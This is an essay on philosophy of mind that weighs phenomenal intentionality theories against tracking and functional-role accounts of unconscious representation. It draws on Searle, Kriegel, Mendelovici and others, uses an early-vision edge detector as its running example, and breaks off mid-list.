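# Representation without intentionality: unconscious processing in cognitive science and neural networks

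## What do representation, intentionality and consciousness mean here?

Intentionality is the philosopher's word for aboutness, and has nothing to do with doing things on purpose. A thought about Paris, a wish for rain and the sight of a cup on a table all have it. Each represents something, or represents that something is so. Many mental states also have a felt side, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. For some decades most philosophers of mind took aboutness and feeling to be independent of each other, but since the 1990s a growing number have argued that aboutness comes from consciousness. This seems to conflict with cognitive science, which explains how people see, speak and move by describing internal representations that nobody feels.

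When a woman looks at a blue cup, some cells early in her visual system respond to the abrupt change in brightness along its rim. Later stages of processing use that response to locate the boundary between the cup and the table. She sees the cup, including its rim, but she is never aware of the cells' response, and paying attention cannot make her aware of it. Vision scientists readily say that the response represents an edge, but in what sense is it about the edge?

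It might be about the edge in the way her thought "that rim is chipped" is about the rim, only simpler and unfelt. Or it might be about the edge only in the way tree rings are about a tree's age. The rings correlate with the age, so anyone who knows this can work out the age from the rings. Much of the disagreement over unconscious representation is about which comparison is better, and whether something in between is possible.

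### Aboutness, content and vehicle

The English word "about" has several senses, and not all of them involve representation. A cat can wander about a room without representing it, to take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* (2002). Philosophers can pick out the sense they want by noting that thoughts can be about things that do not exist, such as Shangri-La, or that thoughts can be wrong. The philosopher John Searle proposed that intentional states are the ones with "conditions of satisfaction", which may or may not be met. A belief can be true or false, an experience accurate or inaccurate, and an intention carried out or not.

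Both approaches have problems (it is unclear, for example, whether the thought that Hamlet is a prince is simply false), but they give a rough test. The woman's cells could respond when there is no edge, since a stray electrical pulse might trigger them. People disagree about whether that response would be a mistake, as a false belief is, or merely a response with an unusual cause.

The content of an intentional state is what it represents. The content of her thought is that the rim is chipped, and somebody across the table can have a separate thought with the same content. If the edge state has a content, it is presumably something like "edge here, running this way". Another candidate is "sudden change of brightness on this part of the retina", and we can't tell from the example alone which is right.

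The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the content. For the edge state, it is the firing of those cells. A vehicle need not resemble its content. The word "red" can be printed in black ink, and nothing about the firing has to be sharp or curved. A vehicle can also be something other than a burst of firing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists the chemical connections between populations of neurons and abstract mathematical properties of neural activity among the things a scientist might mean by a neural representation.

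None of this decides whether the edge state has intentionality, which depends partly on how the word is defined. Mendelovici and Bourget (2018), in *Consciousness and Intentionality*, define it by example, as the thing we notice in our own conscious thoughts and visual experiences and are tempted to describe with words like "about" and "of". Nobody notices this in the edge state, so on this definition the edge state has intentionality only if it turns out to be the same kind of thing as the conscious examples.

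Other philosophers, following Wilfrid Sellars, treat intentionality as something people posit to explain one another's behaviour. According to Mendelovici and Bourget's *Naturalizing intentionality* (2014), many of them take it to be a posit of cognitive science as well. On that view, the edge state looks like a fair candidate for intentionality from the start. Mendelovici and Bourget concede in their later paper that the choice of definition is terminological. The choice still affects which side has the burden of proof.

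### Felt and unfelt states

Philosophers usually explain phenomenal consciousness with Thomas Nagel's phrase: a state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. There is something it is like to have a headache, or to see the blue of the cup. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person in dreamless sleep who still senses the position of her limbs, in that she adjusts them, though this presumably feels like nothing to her. On the ordinary view, the edge state also feels like nothing to the woman, even though she is wide awake and this early response helps her to have the conscious experience of seeing the rim.

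The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes consciousness in the felt sense from access consciousness, which a state has when it is available for reasoning and for controlling action, including report. The edge state seems to lack access consciousness too, since the woman cannot report it or reason from it. But the claim that aboutness comes from consciousness is about feeling, so access matters to it only if access and feeling turn out to occur together.

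Saying that the woman sees the cup describes her at the personal level, while saying that her visual system finds an edge or judges depth describes part of her cognitive system, at the subpersonal level. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the distinction to Daniel Dennett's *Content and Consciousness* (1969).

Whether or not the edge state is genuinely about anything, it carries information about the rim, since it tends to occur when there is an edge in that place and not otherwise. Arguably it also has the function of corresponding to edges. Later processing depends on it. This makes it a tracking representation, meaning a state that guides processing and either carries information about some condition or has the function of corresponding to it. The rings in a tree trunk are not tracking representations, because nothing in the tree uses them as a record of its age.

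Calling the edge state a representation deliberately leaves open whether it is conscious and whether it is about the edge in the way a thought is. Hardly anyone objects to using the word in this limited sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), all parties accept that unconscious states track things in the environment and play roles in processing, and the main disagreement is about whether such states are really intentional.

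### The phenomenal intentionality theory

The phenomenal intentionality theory is the view that consciousness constitutes some intentionality, or aboutness, and that all other intentionality derives at least partly from it. In *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program* (2013), Kriegel traces the term "phenomenal intentionality" to papers by Brian Loar and by Terence Horgan and John Tienson that circulated in the late 1990s, but he thinks Franz Brentano and his students were arguing about the same thing a century earlier. Coleman, in *Intentionality, Qualia, and the Stream of Unconsciousness*, presents the theory as a possible way to reconcile two views of the mark of the mental. Brentano thought it was aboutness, while other philosophers thought it was felt quality. If felt quality gives rise to aboutness, both views are partly right.

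Kriegel describes intentionality as first arising at one point and then spreading to other things. On the phenomenal theory, it first arises with a certain kind of felt experience, and things without feeling, such as sentences and pictures, derive their intentionality from that experience. Defenders of the theory, who differ a good deal in how much they claim, argue for it partly from introspection and partly from the failures of other theories.

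| Version | Claim | What follows for the edge state | Defenders include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Consciousness constitutes some intentional states. | Nothing. | Charles Siewert, David Chalmers |
| Moderate | Consciousness either constitutes an intentional state or at least partly grounds it, and this holds for every such state. | It is about the edge only if it is conscious, or owes its content at least partly to states that are. | John Searle, Brian Loar, Terence Horgan and John Tienson, Uriah Kriegel, Adam Pautz |
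| Strong | Consciousness constitutes every intentional state. | It is about the edge only if it is itself conscious. | David Pitt, Katalin Farkas, Angela Mendelovici |

One thing grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first. On many accounts of language, for instance, words mean what they do in virtue of what speakers intend to communicate. Defenders of the moderate version think that at least some unfelt mental states similarly have their contents in virtue of felt ones. Intentionality that depends on other intentionality in this way is called "derived", and the kind it comes from is called "original".

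The weak version hardly belongs in the table, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a weakening of the theory rather than a version of it. It follows from representationalism, the popular view that felt states are a special kind of intentional state. Someone can accept the weak version and still think that the edge state is about the edge independently of experience.

Most defenders of the general approach accept the moderate version. Relatively few accept the strong one, because there may be too few felt states to account for every intentional state. For example, a person still believes that grass is green while she sleeps without dreaming. Mendelovici and Bourget still argue for the strong version. In her own 2018 book, Mendelovici goes further and claims that intentional states are identical to felt states, as Woodward explains in a review of the book, *Primer, proposal,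 and paradigm*.

*Naturalizing intentionality* uses "strong" for what is now called the moderate version and "extreme" for what is now called the strong version. In the table, "every" covers only actual intentional states, so even a defender of the strong version can allow that some merely possible creature might have thoughts without feelings.

The main rival theories make no appeal to feeling. On a tracking theory, a state's content comes from its causal, informational or historical links with things in the world, so the edge state is about the edge because of how it is linked to edges. On a functional role theory, content comes from a state's causal relations to other internal states, sensory input and behaviour, so the edge state's content depends on its role in the system. On either theory, the woman's thought and her cells' response can get their contents from the same kind of relation.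 One could combine a tracking theory with the phenomenal theory by claiming that consciousness is itself a kind of tracking, and Mendelovici and Bourget attribute a view of this type to Kriegel. They still treat the theories as alternatives because different considerations bear on each.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

The edge state is one of a great many. Cognitive scientists also posit unfelt representations of grammatical structure, and of the visual information that guides a reaching hand. For the phenomenal intentionality theory this makes trouble, because the following claims do not fit together:

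- Cognitive scientists posit unconscious states that have content, in the sense of being about things, and they are right to.
- Those states have no felt character.
- All intentionality comes from consciousness.

Suppose the edge state is about the edge. Then its aboutness must come from consciousness. On the strong version, it must come from the felt character of the edge state itself, but that state has no felt character, so this is a contradiction. On the moderate version, the aboutness might come from another state that is felt, so there is a contradiction only if the edge state has no suitable link to a felt state.

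It is not obvious what the link would be. The sleeper's belief about grass can become a conscious thought tomorrow, and Searle bases his account on this, treating an unconscious belief as a disposition to have conscious states. The edge state never becomes conscious. It is also "occurrent", meaning that it happens at a particular moment, unlike a belief that stays in the background for years.

Tracking theorists can drop the claim that all intentionality comes from consciousness. Phenomenal intentionality theorists can't, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts their replies into three kinds. One is eliminativism, which denies that the unconscious states in question are intentional. Searle holds this view about any state that could not become conscious, which covers most of what cognitive scientists posit, and he presents it as conflicting with their science. Mendelovici is also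 an eliminativist but sees little conflict, because she thinks the science needs only tracking and functional role.

Inflationists say that the states are conscious and that the person is merely unaware of the experience. Pitt, Bourget and Coleman think this may be true of some states usually called unconscious. Saying the same of every edge detector in the visual system would be a large claim, and Mendelovici and Bourget doubt that inflationism could cover all the states cognitive scientists describe.

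The remaining reply, derivativism, is that the edge state is unfelt but has content derived from something else. For Kriegel, the content derives from an ideal interpreter, a perfectly rational and well-informed being who would ascribe it to the state. Derived content still counts as intentionality, so only the moderate version allows this reply.

Philosophers combine these answers in different ways. Horgan has co-written papers that grant derived intentionality to some subpersonal states, and another that stresses how little cognitive science would lose by adopting eliminativism. Mendelovici denies that early visual processing is intentional but, according to Woodward, thinks that blindsight likely involves unnoticed experience. Patients with blindsight respond correctly to things they say they cannot see.

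## Why hold that only conscious states are genuinely about anything?

Anyone who denies that the edge state is about the edge needs a reason. Phenomenal intentionality theorists have several arguments, four of which are relevant here. All four start from conscious thoughts and experiences. Drawing conclusions about states that nobody feels requires a further step, and some of the arguments support that step better than others.

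### Searle's connection principle

Hesperus and Phosphorus are old names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both the planet Venus. A man who doesn't know this might believe that Hesperus is beautiful without believing that Phosphorus is. His belief is about Venus, but it represents Venus in one particular way, as the evening star. Searle calls this the "aspectual shape" of the belief.

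Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, argued from aspectual shape to the claim that all unconscious intentionality must be accessible in principle to consciousness. He named this claim the connection principle. His argument is intricate, but a simplified version, with the edge state added at the end, goes like this:

1. Every intentional state represents its object under some aspect.
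2. While a state is unconscious, the only facts about it are neurophysiological, and these do not settle any aspect.
3. So an unconscious state can have an aspect only through the conscious state that it could become or produce.
4. So a state that could never become conscious is not intentional.
5. The edge state could never become conscious, so it is not intentional.

Suppose the man is cooking dinner and not thinking about the sky. On Searle's account, he still believes that Hesperus is beautiful, because if the belief became conscious he would think of the planet as the evening star. The edge state has no conscious version to supply an aspect, so the argument applies directly to early vision, as Searle intended.

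Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, reconstructs the argument in more detail and finds step 2 the most contentious. Neurons pass on electrical impulses, but they also stand in causal and informational relations to things outside the head, and tracking theorists hope to use those relations to explain aspects. Searle replies that such relations are too coarse to explain aspects, relying on the example of rabbits and their parts, which belongs to the next argument.

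Step 2 may also cause trouble for Searle's own view of unconscious beliefs. Prata, in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*, argues that this view is incompatible with unconscious mental causation. If the man's belief has no aspect of its own while he cooks, it is hard to see how the aspect could help explain anything he does then.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Van Gulick objects that Searle builds consciousness into his notion of aspectual shape, and that the argument fails on a less contentious notion. The example suggests what a less contentious notion might be. The man may have one stored record of a light that appears after sunset and another of a light that appears before dawn, with nothing connecting the two. One part of the woman's visual system may respond to the rim of the cup as a jump in brightness, and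 another part as a jump in depth. These look like two ways of representing one rim, and neither seems to need consciousness. Searle could insist that this isn't what he means by an aspect, but then step 1 needs more support, because it is no longer obvious that every intentional state has an aspect in his sense.

Martin Davies gives a more conciliatory reply in *Consciousness and the varieties of aboutness* (1994). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allows that Searle might be right about one kind of intentionality, but thinks cognitive science also uses other kinds that do not depend on consciousness. If so, the edge state could be about the edge without having the kind of aboutness that the man's belief has. This reply works only if there is another kind of aboutness, not just another use of the word.

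### What "potentially conscious" means

Searle's principle also depends on what it takes for a state to be able to become conscious. Searle says the principle conflicts with cognitive science, but Fodor and Lepore argue in *What Is The Connection Principle?* that he has not provided a plausible reading on which it does.

Perhaps the principle only means that a creature with no capacity for consciousness could not have intentional states. That is plausible enough, and it does not conflict with cognitive science, because cognitive scientists study people, who are conscious much of the time. Or perhaps it means that for any unconscious thought, some other thought with the same content could be conscious. This does not conflict with cognitive science either. For example, many linguists hold that children learning English unconsciously use principles about noun phrases, and linguists have conscious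 thoughts with the same content when they discuss those principles.

Fodor and Lepore think Searle's claim creates a conflict only if it means that each particular unconscious state could itself have been conscious. They doubt that claim because becoming conscious usually changes what a state does, and what a state does helps to determine what kind of state it is. When someone has a word on the tip of her tongue, her guesses tend to have the right first letter and number of syllables. On one standard explanation, her representation of the word is active, but not active enough to be conscious. Once it crosses the threshold, it has very different effects. Fodor and Lepore therefore suggest that her particular unconscious state might not have been able to be conscious, much as a particular shout perhaps could not have been a whisper, even though a shout and a whisper can have the same content.

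Kriegel proposes that a state is potentially conscious if the laws of psychology allow it to be conscious. He wants to exclude more remote possibilities, since in a very thin sense even an amoeba could have been conscious. This restriction is sensible and presumably rules out the edge state, but it doesn't resolve the worry about the tip of the tongue.

Fodor and Lepore admit that their objection is technical. It also tells us less about the edge state than one might expect, because it assumes that the unconscious states in question have content. An eliminativist can accept their point that some unconscious states might be unable to become conscious, but deny that those states have content. The objection is a bigger problem for Searle, whose account of unconscious beliefs depends on their potential to become conscious. Pitt criticises Searle from the opposite direction, arguing that a state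 should have to be felt, not just capable of being felt, to be intentional.

### Rabbits and quus

A woman thinks that rabbits have tails. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, such as ears and legs still attached to it, so anything that causes her to think "rabbit" comes from both. The philosopher W. V. Quine used examples like this to argue that people's behaviour does not settle what they refer to.

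Saul Kripke made a similar point with arithmetic. He defined an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. So 7 quus 5 is 12, but 68 quus 57 is 5 rather than 125. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, every sum she has done fits both operations. Kripke asked what makes it true that she meant plus, rather than quus, by "plus".

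Even if she was disposed all along to say 125, that doesn't show she meant plus, because she has only finitely many dispositions. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, and one could define another operation that differs from plus only for those numbers.

Horgan, Tienson, Graham and others turn this into an argument for phenomenal intentionality:

1. People have thoughts with determinate contents, such as thoughts about rabbits and about plus.
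2. The physical facts about their brains, behaviour and surroundings fit other contents equally well.
3. Thinking about rabbits feels different from thinking about undetached rabbit parts, and likewise for other such pairs.
4. So determinate content comes from felt character.

Horgan and Tienson (2002) defend step 3 by introspection. They claim that what it is like to think that rabbits have tails differs from what it would be like to think that collections of undetached rabbit parts have "tail-subsets". They argue that the difference is not only in the words that run through the thinker's head, since people often think without words, as when someone in a workshop reaches for a tool that is out of sight while chatting about something else. They also point out that "visiting relatives can be boring" feels different when taken to be about making visits than when taken to be about the visitors,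 although the sounds are the same.

Not everyone finds this when they introspect. Wilson (2003), in *Intentionality and Phenomenology*, reports thinking that George Bush was President and having images of a televised speech. After a short break he had the same thought again, but with nothing "distinctly Bush-like" about the experience. He concedes that he may have been wrong about what he felt, or even about what he was thinking. He also suspects that people's reports vary with the theories they already hold, which would make introspection a poor way to decide between those theories.

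Even if Horgan and Tienson are right about rabbits, it is harder to see how felt character could settle whether someone means plus or quus. The two functions differ in their answers to particular sums. A feeling she has on one occasion would have to settle all of those answers, including those to sums she will never consider.

### The cost of the determinacy argument

The determinacy argument commits its defenders to dualism, the view that consciousness is something over and above the physical. Under step 2, all the physical facts together leave content open. If felt character settles content, then the physical facts must leave felt character open too, since otherwise they would settle content by way of felt character and step 2 would be false. The phenomenal intentionality theory does not by itself imply dualism, and Pautz, who defends the theory, objects to the determinacy argument for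 related reasons. Anyone with good grounds for physicalism has equally good grounds for rejecting step 2.

A physicalist could weaken the step and say only that facts about tracking and functional role do not determine content. Some other physical fact, perhaps the one that makes a thought conscious, would then determine it. Kriegel raises a difficulty for Searle that also applies here. If some subtle natural relation connects a conscious thought with rabbits and not with rabbit parts, why couldn't an unconscious state stand in the same relation? The physicalist might answer that any state in that relation would be conscious. This view is possible, but it needs an account of the relation, which examples like quus do not provide.

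Even if the determinacy argument works, it shows only that there is no determinate content without consciousness. Perhaps nothing settles whether the edge state's content is "edge here" or "sudden change of brightness on this part of the retina". Concluding that the state has no content at all requires another premise.

### Does content go along with feeling?

The case for phenomenal intentionality more generally has a related gap. Horgan and Tienson ask the reader to imagine a phenomenal duplicate, a creature whose whole life feels exactly like the reader's. When the reader seems to see a picture hanging crooked, so does the duplicate, and each experience is accurate only if a crooked picture is there. They conclude that felt character alone determines a kind of content. Their case is related to the brain in a vat, which has the same experiences as a normal person without the normal surroundings.

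Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, point out that this dependence goes only one way. If creatures that feel alike must have the same contents, it doesn't follow that creatures with the same contents must feel alike. In one experiment, Paul Bach-y-Rita gave blind people a kind of vision by connecting a camera to a device that stimulated the skin of their backs. Horgan and Tienson's argument doesn't rule out that these people had the same visual contents as a sighted person, although the experience presumably felt very different. It also doesn't rule out that a creature with no feelings at all could have those contents.

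Horgan and Tienson could add that content never occurs without the matching felt character. This would cover the edge state, but Bailey and Richards think it creates a new problem. If content and felt character always vary together, a representationalist can say that content explains felt character. Horgan and Tienson would need a separate reason for thinking that felt character explains content instead.

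The addition is also doubtful for ordinary thoughts. Of two people who expect meatloaf for dinner, one might picture a plate of it and the other the grandmother who used to make it. The same image of the plate might also accompany a thought about soy-loaf. Bailey and Richards use this example against accounts that treat the relevant feelings as sensory, but Horgan and Tienson think there is also a non-sensory feeling of thinking a particular thought.

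A more modest position is that several different feelings can each be enough for the same content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this would accommodate Wilson's report about his two thoughts, as long as he had some feeling on both occasions. The position still requires an argument that at least one such feeling must be present, which is the point in dispute about the edge state.

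### Colour and the mismatch argument

A different argument concerns what tracking theories imply about colour. When someone sees a blue cup, her experience seems to track the way its surface reflects light of different wavelengths, which is known as its reflectance. But the experience doesn't seem to be about wavelengths. Mendelovici and Bourget discuss several versions of the argument, and the basic idea is this:

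1. Colour experiences track reflectances, or something similarly complex and physical.
2. If tracking determined their content, they would represent those reflectances.
3. They do not represent reflectances.
4. So tracking does not determine the content of colour experiences.

Several kinds of evidence support step 3. Purple looks like a mixture of other hues while blue does not, and nothing in the structure of reflectances corresponds to this difference. A person who sees a particular shade of blue cannot work out from her experience how the surface reflects light, and she doesn't behave as though she knew. Taste shows similar mismatches. Some compounds are very similar to aspartame in structure but taste very different, while many dissimilar compounds all taste bitter.

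Pautz and Mendelovici think that colour experiences represent the simple, qualitative colours that objects seem to have. David Chalmers calls these "Edenic" colours, and they are not physical properties. The phenomenal intentionality theory can easily allow for them, since the content of an experience then matches its felt character. But if physical objects have no such colours, the surprising consequence is that ordinary colour experience, such as seeing a blue cup, is reliably wrong.

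Tracking theorists can reply that an experience represents reflectance under a special "mode of presentation", so that reflectance doesn't strike the perceiver as reflectance, just as a man who admires Hesperus is thinking of Venus without realising it. Mendelovici and Bourget answer that the mode of presentation would then fully explain content as we ordinarily understand it, and the tracked property would explain none of it. This seems to me too quick as a general objection to modes of presentation, because it matters which planet the man is admiring, but it does show that tracking leaves out something important about colour experience.

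The argument does not extend well to the edge state. Much of the evidence that colour experience fails to represent reflectance comes from how coloured things look, and things do not look any way to the woman's early visual cells. The evidence from inference and behaviour could extend to unconscious states, but there it may favour the tracking theory. Later stages of processing use the edge state to locate the boundary of the cup, roughly as one would expect if the state's content were "edge here". So someone could accept that the tracking theory gives the wrong contents for colour experience and still think it gives the right ones for early vision.

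The mismatch argument can remove a reason for treating tracking as aboutness. If tracking isn't what makes conscious experiences about things, then it is no longer obvious that tracking something is enough for a state to be about it. The disjunction problem could be used in the same way. It is the problem that simple causal theories let a thought about horses count as about either horses or cows seen on a dark night.

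### Is tracking enough?

The last argument is more general, and applies to the edge state more directly than the others do apart from Searle's. When the cells respond to the rim, a causal chain runs from the rim to the cells. Similar chains run between all sorts of things, such as rainfall and the width of a tree's rings. Why should a chain of this kind make what lies at its far end present to anybody? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes worries like this to Laurence BonJour and Mendelovici, and they suggest the following argument:

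1. A tracking relation connects an internal state with some item in the environment.
2. That connection does not explain why anyone should be able to introspect the item, reason about it or in any sense entertain it.
3. A state is genuinely about an item only if it makes the item available to someone in some such way.
4. So tracking is not enough for genuine aboutness.

Felt character is supposed to better explain how a state can be about something, because it is hard to conceive of someone having a reddish experience without anything thereby seeming red to them.

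A tracking theorist can accept step 2 and add a further requirement to tracking. If the problem is that the item is not available for reasoning, then presumably a state with the right role in reasoning would solve it. Defenders of the argument reply that it is equally unclear why having a certain role should make a state represent anything. They think someone must also entertain the content, which is difficult to explain without mentioning consciousness. But if "entertaining" just means being consciously aware, step 3 assumes what the argument was meant to show. Van Gulick makes a similar complaint about aspectual shape.

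Davies would also object to step 3. The step is plausible for a person's thoughts, since it would be odd to say that the woman is thinking about the rim if the rim is in no way available to her. But nobody supposes that the edge state by itself makes the rim available to her. A cognitive scientist who calls it a representation may mean a kind of aboutness that doesn't involve such availability. If so, the argument shows only that the edge state lacks the kind that does.

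### Ott's objection

The phenomenal intentionality theory faces a similar question. *Phenomenal Intentionality and the Problem of Representation* (Ott 2016) describes Jane, who rests her hand on a mossy boulder near a waterfall. Even if the felt character of her experience explains why it is about something, what makes it about the boulder and not the waterfall?

Tracking theorists can say that an experience represents a boulder because the boulder causes it. According to Ott, phenomenal intentionality theorists cannot say this, because they think the content of an experience depends only on what the experience is like in itself. They need a relation that depends only on what the experience and the boulder are each like, just as whether one thing has more mass than another depends only on the mass of each. Ott thinks the only candidate is resemblance. An experience with a "squarish" character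 would represent square things because it somehow shares their squareness.

This sounds odd, since an experience of a square is not itself square. Ott supposes that the experience has squareness in some other way, which he admits is obscure. He thinks the idea is worth pursuing, but invites readers who find it absurd to count it against the phenomenal intentionality theory.

Phenomenal intentionality theorists have other options. Pautz and Bourget hold that consciousness is itself a relation to something outside the mind, such as abstract properties or propositions. This gives up an advantage Kriegel claims for phenomenal intentionality theory, that it explains thoughts about Bigfoot without requiring a relation to anything. Mendelovici instead questions whether intentionality requires a relation to the outside world. Jane's experience would get its content from how it feels, and whether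 it also connects her with the boulder would be a separate question.

Mendelovici's answer is consistent, but it makes the insufficiency argument look less one-sided, because the phenomenal theory also has trouble explaining something. The tracking theory connects the edge state with an actual edge but has trouble explaining how that edge is present to anyone, while the phenomenal theory explains how a boulder seems present to Jane but not easily how this connects with the actual boulder.

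### No content, or content of another kind

Kriegel describes a fish that detects an approaching whale and flees. The fish's brain state carries information about what is coming, but there may be no fact about whether the information concerns a whale or undetached whale parts. He suggests that the state might not be genuinely intentional, and that the information it carries might still explain the fish's behaviour. This matters because one of Searle's reasons for counting unconscious beliefs as genuinely intentional was that they explain what people do.

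In the cases of the fish and the edge state, one could conclude either that the state has no content and merely carries information, or that its content is indeterminate or of a different kind from the content of conscious thoughts.

Suppose the edge state's content is indeterminate between "edge here" and "sudden change of brightness here". If a stray electrical pulse sets off the cells when there is neither an edge nor a change of brightness, the state is wrong on both readings, so it is mistaken despite the indeterminacy. If a sharp shadow falls across the table, there is a change of brightness but no edge of any object. The state is right on the second reading and wrong on the first, and there may be no fact about whether it is mistaken. On the view that the state has no content, it isn't mistaken in either case, and the pulse is only an unusual cause of it.

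To conclude that the edge state has no content, one must add that all content must be determinate, or that it must have an aspect in Searle's sense, or that it must be present to someone. These are substantial claims, and they are most plausible for conscious thought, where the arguments began. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether deeply unconscious states count as mental. They would have more reason to care if not counting these states as mental meant losing the explanations they provide, but Kriegel's fish example suggests that it might not.

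## What do these theorists grant to cognitive science instead?

Even if the edge state is not about anything, a vision scientist can still say that it tracks edges and that later processing uses it, and phenomenal intentionality theorists can agree. Several of them think this is all the scientist needs to mean by calling the state a representation, although they disagree about what to call this kind of representation and what it lacks.

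### What both sides accept

George Graham, Terence Horgan and John Tienson made a conciliatory case of this kind in a 2007 handbook chapter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides agree that unconscious states track things, play functional roles and have no felt character, and that it can be fruitful to treat these states as if they represented certain contents.

Suppose researchers discover that the woman's cells respond more strongly to upright edges than to slanted ones, and that a later stage of processing doesn't use this response in dim light. Both sides will accept both findings, since the first is about tracking and the second is about functional role. It is hard to think of an ordinary finding about early vision that only one side could accept.

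These theorists agree that it is useful to treat a state as if it represented something, much as people treat a thermostat as if it wanted the room to be warmer. They also agree that the cells really do track edges, which helps to explain why it is useful to treat the cells as representing edges.

The argument suggests that cognitive science would lose little if eliminativism were true, but not that it is true. Graham, Horgan and Tienson may not be eliminativists themselves, since the same encyclopedia entry attributes to their chapter the view that unfelt states can get intentionality from their functional relations to felt ones.

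### Mendelovici's four classes

Mendelovici (2010), in *Mental Representation and Closely Conflated Topics*, identified mental representation with phenomenal consciousness. She argued that anything else that seems both mental and representational is either derived from mental representation in some way or a case of "non-mental representation".

Her later book, *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018), develops this position. Woodward's *Primer, proposal, and paradigm* explains that Mendelovici uses "TR-representation" (presumably for "tracking" and "role") for non-intentional representation that arises from causal relations. A TR-representation is much like a tracking representation, so the edge state seems to be a TR-representation of an edge. She denies that it is about the edge, because she thinks causal relations are the wrong kind of thing to produce aboutness.

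Mendelovici also recognises derived representation, which depends on what people are disposed to ascribe to themselves. Someone thinking about democracy may have very little before their mind. But if they would say on reflection that they meant a system in which people choose their government, they derivatively represent that richer content. Mendelovici does not count this as intentionality. Stratman (2021), in a review also titled *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*, gives two of Mendelovici's reasons, which are that derived content is relative to the person who ascribes it and that it can be indeterminate.

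Mendelovici sorts unconscious states by whether they are personal or subpersonal, and by whether they are occurrent or "standing", like a belief that stays in the background. She holds that a standing personal state, such as the belief that the Acropolis is in Athens, is a disposition to accept that one represents this, rather than an intentional state. Occurrent personal states include the perceptions of a driver who reaches home "on autopilot". She thinks these perceptions are probably felt, although the driver doesn't notice the feeling.

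The edge state belongs to the subpersonal occurrent class, along with other information-processing states in the visual system. Mendelovici thinks these states are TR-representations at best. She suggests that the driver's perceptions are secretly felt, but she doesn't suggest this about the visual system's states. They aren't derived representations either, because the woman has no disposition to ascribe the content "edge here, running this way" to herself.

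Subpersonal standing states include representations of the rules of grammar and what vision scientists call the assumptions of the visual system. For example, a shaded disc lighter at the top usually looks like a bump, while one darker at the top looks like a dent. A common explanation is that the visual system assumes light comes from above. People do not ordinarily ascribe such assumptions to themselves, so Mendelovici denies that they are even derived representations, but she allows that they may be TR-representations.

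It is less clear what a standing assumption tracks than what the edge state tracks. The edge state comes and goes as edges do, but the woman's assumption that light comes from above stays constant. She would presumably keep it through an afternoon in a room with all its lamps on the floor. The assumption may track the general fact that light usually comes from above, or it may count as a representation only because of its role in interpreting shading.

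The second answer faces an objection that Mendelovici herself makes to functional role theories, which is that a state's role within a system does not give it a determinate content. For example, a visual system that assumes light comes from above would produce the same results with the shaded discs as one that follows a rule that things lighter at the top are bumps. Since TR-representation is not intentionality, she can accept that nothing determines which content the state has. But a vision scientist who prefers the first description may mean that the state has that content and not the other.

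It is also unclear what counts as ascribing a content to oneself. A linguist might accept a theory that all English speakers unconsciously represent a certain principle about pronouns, and conclude that she does too. Does her unconscious grammar then have derived content, while her neighbour's does not? Mendelovici could reply that the linguist ascribes the principle to a part of her mind, not to herself as a person. This seems reasonable, but the answer then depends on the line between a person and her parts, which is not always easy to draw.

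### Kriegel's two notions

In *Two Notions of Mental Representation*, Kriegel (2013) distinguishes objective from subjective representation. Roughly, a state objectively represents what it tracks and subjectively represents what it presents to its subject. He introduces both notions by example, to avoid building a theory into their definitions. When a woman sees a cup, her experience both tracks the cup and presents it to her, so the difference is easy to overlook. Kriegel describes four cases in which a state does not both track and present the same thing.

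In the first, a brain physically just like Kriegel's has been in a vat since he was born. A machine stimulates it at random, and the brain's experiences happen to match his. Whenever the machine is in a state he calls S1, the brain has an experience like his when he sees an apple. Does the brain's experience represent an apple or S1? Many philosophers, following Hilary Putnam, say S1, because that is what regularly causes the experience. Kriegel calls the question "silly". He thinks the experience objectively represents S1 and subjectively represents an apple, or at least something that looks like one, since the experience doesn't specify the fruit's biochemistry. His own experience has the same subjective content but a different objective content.

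Conversely, in the second case, objective content stays the same while subjective content changes. Someone's colour experiences are inverted, so that snow looks black to her and a clear sky looks yellow. Her experiences track the same surface features as other people's, but present different colours to her.

The third case, objective representation without subjective representation, is the most familiar. A tree's rings track its age without presenting it to the tree, and a thermometer tracks the temperature without presenting it to the thermometer.

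For the opposite combination, Kriegel imagines a soul in an otherwise empty world, with a random series of experiences that happen to be just like the reader's. These experiences present to the soul the same things that the reader's experiences present to the reader, but there is nothing for them to track.

The edge state is in the same category as the thermometer because it tracks the edge without presenting it to anyone. Kriegel allows that subjective representation may turn out to occur only at the personal level, and objective representation only at the subpersonal level, but he does not define them that way, and he thinks his distinction is deeper than the one between levels.

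The four cases show at most that there are two notions of representation. Kriegel acknowledges that someone could accept both notions and still deny that anything fits the subjective one, or hold that subjective representation is a complicated kind of objective representation. A tracking theorist may doubt that the solitary soul is possible, since on her view nothing would give its experiences content. Kriegel still thinks there is a presumption in favour of two properties. Someone who says that the envatted brain's experience represents S1 rather than S27 is right, and so is someone who says that it represents an apple rather than an elephant, but for a different reason.

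The comparison with tree rings might make the concession seem small. A scientist who calls the edge state a representation presumably thinks it has more in common with a map than with a tree trunk. But Kriegel also regards causal and evolutionary theories of content as promising accounts of objective representation, and some of them require much more than a correlation. He attributes the following conditions to Ruth Millikan:

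1. Some system uses the state.
2. In the past, states of this type occurred mostly when the represented condition was present.
3. The system can perform its biological function because of the first two facts.

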